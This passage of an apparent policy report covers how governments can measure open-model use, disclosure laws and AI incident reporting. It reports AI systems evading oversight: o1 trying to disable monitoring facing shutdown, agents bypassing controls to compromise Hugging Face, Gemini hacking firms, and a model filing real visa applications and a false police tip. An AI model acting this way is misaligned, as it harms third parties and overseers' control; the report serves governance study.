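Making a derivative usually takes more effort than downloading a model, so the number of derivatives is probably a better sign of real interest. The count still contains errors, such as a spike in June 2024 that was caused by spam and that Lambert and Brand's filter didn't remove. People who make harmful versions also have good reason not to name the parent model. Casper and colleagues describe ways to infer a model's parent from its weights, but checking all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current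 methods don't handle models merged from several parents. Developers can instead put a hidden mark in the weights, though ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make it undetectable.

Traffic figures, which count the tokens (pieces of text) that models read and write, are closer to actual use. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in a year, although its Llama models still accounted for 11% of new derivatives that February. Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten most used open models each month, so a developer whose traffic is spread over many models can disappear from the figures. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because it has a limited set of users and favours models that lack an API elsewhere.

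Cloud companies could fill some of this gap. A provider that offers ready-made models knows which ones each customer uses and how much. But it may know only the amount billed if a customer rents a bare machine and installs a model on it.

Surveys can reach people who run models privately, provided that they answer honestly and know what they are using. Office workers may not know which model their software uses, and criminals are unlikely to respond. Stein (2026) adds in *How are AI agents used?* that surveys often fail to distinguish ordinary chatbots from agents, which use outside tools to carry out tasks. More specific surveys can still be useful. Stein cites one of 306 people who build or deploy agents, 68% of whom typically let an agent take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

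### Developers' usage reports

Developers of closed services have the best records of use, and some publish summaries. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studies hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Five of its six authors work for Perplexity, which makes Comet. Outsiders could hardly have done this study and can't easily check it.

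Reports from different companies are also hard to combine. Stein compared how much of the activity in each was computer and mathematical work:

| Service | Period | Share of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Copilot | January–September 2024 | 6.5% |
| Perplexity's Comet | July–October 2025 | 30.4% |
| Claude.ai | November 2025 | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | May 2024–June 2025 | 36.6% |
| Claude through an API | November 2025 | 51.7% |
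| OpenRouter | May–November 2025 | 58.0% |

This variation partly reflects real differences in use, since programmers are more likely than the public to use an API. It also reflects differences in measurement, since OpenRouter's figure is a share of tokens, Comet's is a share of queries, and Microsoft's method spreads each activity over many occupations. A government could remove much of the variation due to measurement by asking every company to use the same categories and unit.

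### The census of agent tools

Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a way to study agents without asking developers for their records. Agents often connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Programmers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools for tasks such as sending an email or moving cryptocurrency.

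Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from two public websites and used a language model to discard those that were not genuine, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools by what they did. Fourteen experts checked samples and agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads information, reasons about it or takes action.

Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. The share of downloads going to tools that take action, such as editing files, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This share matters because an agent that can only read a bank statement can't take money from the account. Stein also used the method in a trial with British financial authorities to track tools that make payments.

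The census can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its own service and eight months before OpenAI did.

The census is weakest at measuring use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and those records leave out tools that come already connected to a chatbot. The location data cover even fewer servers, and the paper gives China's share as about 5% in one place and 11% in another. Because open and closed models can use the same tools, the census also doesn't show which kind of model accounts for the growth.

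There is little other information on which models are used and how. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents. Researchers compiled it because even basic questions, such as the fields in which people deploy agents, had no clear answers. It would be good for governments to repeat this kind of census every few months, since it needs nobody's permission.

### The policymaking runway

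NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between when a new ability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. A restriction on open weights works best during that time. UK AISI also sees it as the time defenders have to prepare.

The usual method matches dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies it to a general index of ability. In words, the formula is:

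Gap = release date of the open model − date when a closed model first scored at least as high

For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so the gap was about five months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored two points lower, it would have been matched with GPT-5, from August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months. The margin of error on these scores is larger than two points, so an estimate of the gap for a single model is rough.

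| Estimate | Subject | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
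| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

The June and July estimates all include the same open model, GLM-5.2, yet they range from 3.4 to almost seven months. The choice of tests explains much of this range. When CAISI ran a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's private programming test, they scored 41.7% and 60.7%. Developers can train for public tests, and strong models all score near the top on easy ones, so such tests may understate the gap.

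The gap in months also depends on how points are converted into time. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points, or four months by matching dates. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year, a rate at which eight points would take about seven months. Matching dates seems better for describing the past, because progress comes in jumps and a trend line smooths them out.

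Neither calculation shows how long open models will take to match an ability that has only just appeared in closed models. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index yaroslavvb used, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months is how long GLM-5.2 took to match an older closed model, and it doesn't show when an open model would reach 60. UK AISI likewise says its results don't predict whether open models will match closed models' April 2026 jump in cyber ability.

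A government should therefore also measure how long open models take to match closed ones on specific abilities. Claude Mythos Preview finished the cyber range The Last Ones in April 2026 and the open model Kimi K3 did so in July, so the runway on that measure was under four months, though neither model finished reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra has now finished the harder range, Zero Energy, and the runway for that ability will last until an open model does the same.

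Only part of the runway is usable. If it lasts four months, and officials need one month to test the closed model and two to agree on a response, hospitals and banks have one month to act. If the developer uses the model internally for a month before telling anyone, the government misses that month of the runway. Governments can gain time by preparing the response in advance, which is probably easier than speeding up the tests.

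Models that people can run at home take longer to catch up with the best models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card did so within a year. This lag matters for misuse by individuals, who may use whatever runs on a gaming computer, while a gang can rent a large machine.

### What tracking cannot reach

Some private use that leaves no record could pose serious risks. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used locally run AI models to power a worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. A worm like that would not show up in OpenRouter's traffic because its models run locally.

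Copies also lose their link to the original model. Three groups that repackage models to run more efficiently accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Analysts will undercount the original model's use if they leave out these copies, but may count the same user twice if they include them.

Companies that hold better data have reasons not to share it. Rivals could learn from a hosting company's traffic which models are profitable and which customers are worth approaching. The records can also reveal what a person is working on, or that a law firm has started using a medical model. Longpre and colleagues published a developer's country only if the developer was an organisation, to keep individual users anonymous.

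### Should hosts and cloud providers report?

Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model, because the developer of an open model often can't see what goes wrong. The same reasoning applies to ordinary use. A government could require large hosts to report monthly downloads for each leading model, excluding repeats and counting automated requests separately. Companies that run models for customers could report tokens by model and by broad type of customer.

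The host's records could make the estimate much narrower. In the example with 10 million downloads, if the records showed that between 80% and 85% were automated or repeated, the estimate would narrow to between 1.5 million and 2 million deployments. The cost to a large host would probably be modest, since it already keeps most of these records to run its service.

Totals can still identify customers. If a company reports one customer in Malta's health sector for some model, anyone in Maltese healthcare may be able to guess who it is. The rules should therefore combine or leave out small groups. The regulator could receive the figures promptly and publish them several months later, when they are less useful to competitors. Small hosts should be exempt, because they would add little to the totals and might close rather than pay for compliance.

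A stricter proposal would have hosts check the identity of everyone who downloads a powerful open model and give the names to the government. This is much harder to defend because attackers could avoid the list by getting a copy from a friend or a file-sharing network, leaving mostly students, companies and researchers on it. Safety researchers who download models altered to stop refusing requests would look especially suspicious, and some would stop doing useful work. Hosts could instead keep download records for a limited time and release them only under a court order.

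Cloud providers should report only on models that they run for customers. To find out which models a customer runs on a rented machine, a provider would have to inspect the customer's work, and privacy is one of the main reasons hospitals and banks use open models.

Even a modest reporting duty will push some users towards hosts abroad, such as China's ModelScope, which already offers open models. If reported downloads of a model drop soon after the duty begins but new derivatives keep appearing at the same rate, people have probably moved to another host, and officials should treat the reported totals as a minimum.

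## Requiring developers to disclose and checking what they say

Hosts and cloud providers can report how much people use a model. Developers know other things, such as how the model behaved in tests before release and what their own staff use it for. A disclosure requirement is a legal duty to give such information to the public, a regulator or approved researchers. It costs a government much less than running its own experiments. But the company providing the information would usually prefer it to be reassuring, so somebody has to check it.

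### What only the developer knows

Outside testers see the version of a model that the company chooses to show them. The company has also tested earlier versions and versions without safeguards, and it knows which tests went badly. If the model is closed, the company also knows how many requests its filters block and how many customers it has banned for misuse.

Misuse figures are easy to misread because they include only the misuse a company detects. Suppose two companies each have 10,000 customers who use their models for fraud. One catches 2% of them and reports 200 cases, while the other catches 20% and reports 2,000. The second company looks ten times worse, though it is doing more to stop fraud. A useful report would therefore include how much traffic the company searched and how.

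Internal use is the hardest for outsiders to see, and download counts don't capture it. A company may use a new model for months before selling access to it, and may never release it at all. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out that biosecurity rules apply inside a laboratory whether or not its work ever leaves the building, and argue that AI needs oversight inside companies too. They cite a test in which OpenAI's model o1 tried to disable monitoring 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it was being observed and was about to be shut down.

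### The rules in three states and the EU

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill sponsored by the state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, in 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as a move away from direct rules on how companies operate and towards transparency and reporting. The bill became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

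*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased model weights and uses outside assessors. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

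With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside assessors' involvement. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally.

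New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this, but the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and a new state office must approve any change to the schedule for internal-use summaries. Large developers also file a statement of who owns them and share the office's running costs, so New York already has a small compulsory levy. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, which is much quicker than passing another law.

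Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. The governor signed it in July 2026.

The EU's AI Act sets developers' duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet them. A company that follows the code for a model with systemic risk gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It publishes summaries of these documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce those risks. A company that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with the Act.

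| Rules | Who has the main duties | What the public gets | What the government gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, from January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Framework and transparency reports | Summaries of internal-use risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries of internal-use risk and ownership details | $1 million, then $3 million |
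| Illinois, from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports and audit results | Summaries of internal-use risk and registration details | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | A training-data summary and some safety summaries | Safety framework and model reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

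All four sets of rules also include duties to report serious incidents.

### What the rules leave out

The American penalties are small for the companies that matter most. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.002% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. Suppose publishing an alarming test result would delay a launch and cost the company $20 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it from hiding the result even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum would deter it if the chance of being caught were above about 1.3%. In practice, prosecutors can seek fines for several violations, and exposure might cost the company far more in lawsuits and lost customers than the fine. California's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that ignores its duty to publish basic facts faces no fine under SB 53.

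California and New York define the risk narrowly, as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers therefore don't have to disclose what they know about ordinary fraud or about sexual images made without consent, the misuse that had the strongest evidence of marginal risk in 2024.

Both laws also set a baseline by excluding the risk from information that is publicly available in similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite in its defense a library that has the same information, but not an open model that already gives the same answers. This keeps the baseline from rising with each model release, which suits a standing rule.

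The developer of an open model may publish its transparency report on the same day as the model, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

### Who should receive the information

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues generally favour publication, because journalists, academics and other citizens are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it. Publication also lets customers compare developers. But attackers, competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can read the same documents, so developers have a reason to leave out the most informative details.

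A regulator can receive the details of a dangerous test without helping an attacker. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the authorities complete documents and the public redacted ones. But outsiders can't tell what the regulator does with the complete versions. California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law and restricts them to officials who need to see them. The public couldn't find out if a company sent one page of generalities every quarter and nobody at the Office of Emergency Services objected.

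Approved researchers could work with material that is too sensitive to publish and too large for officials to analyse, such as samples of anonymised conversations. The EU already requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studies of certain risks, but SB 53 has no similar provision. A company with influence over who qualifies could keep out its critics. Researchers also have to be free to publish their conclusions, or they would just be doing unpaid work for the company.

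A sensible division would be for developers to publish test methods and main results, send dangerous details to the regulator, and let approved researchers study usage records. Most of the information that would help the public judge marginal risk, such as how a model compares with web search, belongs in the published material.

### Trust but verify

The California report, which Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto, uses "trust but verify" to describe combining disclosure with independent checks. Developers understand their own models best, so the report says the state should rely on their expertise, but that others must be able to test what they say. As a warning, it cites the energy industry, where companies did not fully share with policymakers what they knew about their effect on the climate. Independent assessment might have brought the evidence out sooner.

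*Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, applies the idea to SB 53. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so this isn't an independent endorsement. *Trust but Verify* also discloses that one of its other contributors has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Office of Emergency Services. It argues that governments face a dilemma because acting early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

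The report also says that this approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. By contrast, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

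The text of SB 53 mostly supports the critics. California can sue a large developer for making a false statement or breaking its own framework, but the law gives no agency the right to test a model or inspect the records behind a report. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the accountability provisions as vague, partly because the law doesn't require independent audits. *Trust but Verify* itself says California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

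### Outside assessors and government tests

The California report distinguishes assessments by a developer's own staff, by contractors and by independent third parties. Third parties can draw on thousands of people with varied backgrounds, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The report recommends that developers disclose how much time and access outside assessors had, who paid them and whether they could speak freely. It cites the testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI disclosed this funding only when OpenAI announced the model's score.

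Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, auditors will have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, and will report on whether the company substantially complied. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from documenting safety processes to showing that they work.

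*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits compare each company with its own standards. If one company promises three tests and runs all three, while another promises ten and runs nine, the auditor passes the first and criticises the second, which ran three times as many tests. Over a few years, companies may learn to promise less. The state could prevent this by setting a minimum list of tests. It could also choose the auditors, since a company that hires its own has some influence over them even if the law calls them independent.

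Government tests provide a more direct check. If a developer reports that its model completed 20% of a set of hacking tasks and a government institute gets 40% from the same model, somebody has made a mistake or hidden something. The EU's AI Office already has a legal right to run such tests, but the British and American institutes do not. A legal right to test should cover versions without the outer safeguards and begin before release. For open models, access before release is the more important of these conditions, because the institute can run the model without anyone's permission once the weights are public.

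### Whistleblowers and independent researchers

Employees may know that a published report is wrong long before an auditor does. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

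Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. The California report noted that these laws may not cover people who report a company for breaking its own safety policy, which can be legal. SB 53 largely closes this gap for large developers by making it a violation to breach their published framework. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees in certain jobs, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protections also leave out contractors, who may do much of the testing.

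Independent researchers who report safety flaws risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, because companies' terms of service often forbid the kind of probing that finds such flaws. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect people who test models in good faith. People who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections, but SB 53 doesn't create any for people who test AI models.

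A safe harbour needs rules about what counts as good faith, or attackers will claim to be researchers when caught. The rules could require researchers to avoid harming other users and to warn affected companies before publishing. Researchers would often have to warn several companies, because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others. Those who study downloaded weights have less to fear, since nobody can close their account. Without a safe harbour, outside researchers will tend to document the flaws of open models in more detail than those of closed ones.

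### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published an index that scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score in 2023 was 37. The three open developers, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, averaged 51, while the seven closed ones averaged 31. In 2024 the overall average rose to 58, partly because developers submitted reports about themselves, and open developers still scored higher than closed ones.

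By the December 2025 edition, the average had fallen to about 40 and openness had become a much poorer guide to a company's score. IBM, which publishes its weights, scored 95. Meta, which had led in 2023 with 54, scored 31, and the Chinese open developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below average on their first appearance. xAI and Midjourney, whose models are closed, had the lowest scores, at 14 each. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, so the fall in the average doesn't measure exactly how much less companies disclosed. Those changes less easily explain Meta's fall from the top score to below average.

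In the 2024 edition, developers earned on average 47% of the points for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing what they did about those risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society. The low score for effects on society is the most troubling for a government trying to measure marginal risk, although open developers often don't have that information.

The index measures how much a company publishes, but a high score is only weak evidence that the information is true. A company could score well with a long report full of errors.

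### How disclosure goes wrong

When disclosure is voluntary, companies decide what to reveal. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, although other developers could have learned from one.

Compulsory reports can be too vague to use. A developer might write that it "assessed biological risk using a range of methods and found it acceptable". It could instead write that the model, with its refusals removed, completed 21 of 50 tasks, compared with 12 for people using web search and 19 for the best open model. Only the second statement lets a regulator check the claim and judge marginal risk. New York's requirement for detail should help, but a regulator will get more comparable answers by specifying the tests, the baseline and the format.

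Developers have legitimate trade secrets to protect, but they can also use trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold other information. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The California report suggests asking whether competitors already know the information. If they do, publishing it does the developer little harm. Trade secrecy may justify withholding a training method, but it rarely justifies withholding a poor score on a common safety test.

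Disclosure requirements fail worst when companies avoid putting risks in writing. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers emailing supervisors about possible design flaws, because those emails may help the other side in a lawsuit. Courts have held companies' own documents against them. A company that follows this advice has little to disclose, though everything it does disclose may be true.

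SB 53 doesn't fully solve this. It requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal-use risk, so a company that makes few assessments will have little to summarise. The company must also explain in its framework how it assesses that risk, but it writes the framework itself. The remedy is to require particular tests and written results. If every large developer had to answer the same ten questions, a blank would be obvious. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, which would make it risky to keep unusually thin records.

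Casper and colleagues call these duties process regulation, because they govern how developers work without limiting what they can build or release. The resulting evidence could well be used to justify stricter laws, which is one objection to these duties. But legislators would still have to decide that the evidence was good enough, and keeping them uninformed is a poor way to protect an industry from bad laws.

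### Free speech

In the US, a company can argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. According to the California report, courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and producing it isn't unduly burdensome. A requirement to express a subjective judgement is more vulnerable to this challenge.

In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against parts of another California law, which required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the requirement probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects.

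A test score, the number of people in an experiment and the amount of computing used in training are facts, while whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable is closer to an opinion. Some of the disclosures SB 53 requires fall in between. A legislature worried about a legal challenge should require more numbers and fewer judgements, which would also make the reports easier to check.

### What open developers can know

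An open developer knows as much as a closed one about its training data, computing and pre-release tests, but after release it can monitor only its own paid service, if it has one. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that a developer's fix reaches only users who install it.

A rule that requires every developer to report misuse will produce misleading comparisons between open and closed models. Suppose a closed developer reports 2,000 cases and an open developer reports 30, all from its own paid service. The open model may be safer, or people may be misusing it thousands of times a day where the developer can't see. Open developers should report which part of the model's use they can see, and regulators shouldn't assume that the rest is free of misuse.

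Even developers of closed models, who see a customer's requests, often can't see what the customer does with the answers. A request for a persuasive email could come from a charity or a fraudster.

Because an open developer learns so little after release, it should have to disclose more beforehand. The most useful disclosures would be test results for the most dangerous version somebody could make by fine-tuning, and a comparison with the open models already available. It would be reasonable to require these a few weeks before the weights are released, so that a government institute has time to repeat the important tests.

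### Foreign developers

Many of the most widely used open models are Chinese, and the American laws may not cover them for reasons unrelated to nationality, such as high computing thresholds. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fall below even the EU's threshold, and California would have to lower its own more than 20-fold to cover both.

Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for this kind of law because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to do some paperwork. SB 53's threshold leaves out models worth knowing about. The same reasoning supports lowering it, especially because the $500 million revenue test would still spare small companies the heaviest duties. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

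SB 53 states no territorial limit for models above the threshold, and New York's law covers any frontier model operating even partly in the state. In practice, these laws influence companies that want to do business in those states. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have created a de facto national standard. A Chinese company that gives its weights away may have no American sales to lose, and a California court can do little to collect a fine in China. Federal law could also override the state rules, as SB 53 acknowledges.

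The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. A foreign developer normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact. But open models without systemic risk are exempt from that duty, so the AI Office may have no representative to contact about many Chinese releases.

Governments can get some of this information by regulating companies in their jurisdiction. They could require a cloud provider that sells access to a Chinese open model to publish the developer's test results or, if there are none, pay for an independent test. Public agencies could refuse to buy services built on a model without such results. These rules would not cover people who download the weights themselves, but they would give foreign developers a commercial reason to disclose.

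Casper and colleagues found in February 2025 that China required developers to register their models, so the Chinese government may already hold useful information. It is doubtful that it would share any of this with the US or the EU. A foreign government can still test an open model itself, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and the developer can't redact the results. But testing the weights won't reveal what dangerous behaviour the developer saw in earlier versions, or what its staff are doing with the next one.

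## Designing duties to report incidents

The transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois also make developers report serious incidents, as does the EU's AI Act. Unlike a transparency report, an incident report describes something that has gone wrong, often in a way nobody had tested for. Several AI systems got out of control in 2026, but most of the reporting rules did not clearly cover what happened, because legislators had much worse events in mind.

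*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing such a system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives. The goal affects the other six. For example, a government needs names and evidence to punish carelessness, but it can learn why models fail without names, and will probably receive more reports if it doesn't require them.

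In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Dixon and Frase of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Companies would have to report the worst events. Voluntary reports can pick up smaller failures, and reports from the public can reveal harm that companies miss or would rather ignore.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their devices to the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals must report deaths involving devices, and patients and doctors may report voluntarily. Aviation has a separate channel for learning from mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA, which removes the pilot's name and has no power to punish anyone. If the pilot reports within ten days, the aviation regulator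 will usually waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident became public in July. According to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report and let an outside group investigate.

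Companies handled other cases less well. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

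In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed visa applications with the US State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but used the real one on a live government site when the copy failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

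None of these cases is known to have injured anyone, and most happened during testing. All involved closed developers, which could search their own records once they knew something was wrong.

### Which rules are binding

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
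| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, but signatories can use it to comply with the Act |
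| White House demand, October 2026 | An incident involving a company's models | Immediately | The White House says so, but has named no penalty |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October 2026 | A "control incident" or near miss | None that binds | No |

The White House demand is the hardest to classify. It came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up by President Trump. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no means of enforcement. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

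The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), it assigned the defence undersecretary Emil Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and has until about mid-February 2027 to settle its approach. In September, several leading developers signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

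A company that ignored the White House might lose contracts or goodwill, but it's hard to see which law it would have broken. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. Older laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But an alarming event in a test may affect neither investors nor personal data.

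GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance, appeared in September 2026. It points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules. GovAI makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

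1. Require developers to report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
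7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two are a breach of a model's weights and a loss of control over a model, each of which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophe, for which the law's usual threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

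The Hugging Face breach didn't kill or injure anyone, so it could probably have qualified only under the fourth heading. California officials said it fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. A legislature could reasonably decide not to require reports of every failed test, but these agents had escaped their developer's controls and broken into another company, and it's hard to imagine a more useful warning short of a disaster.

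OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although it may not have had to. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta write that the hack arguably led to none of these. European Commission guidance, which isn't binding, says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may clarify what the definition covers.

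The broadest definition is in voluntary American guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. In a "control incident", an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the operator's means of overseeing it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face breach would qualify. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like a control incident too, though it is debatable whether an incomplete form is "significant".

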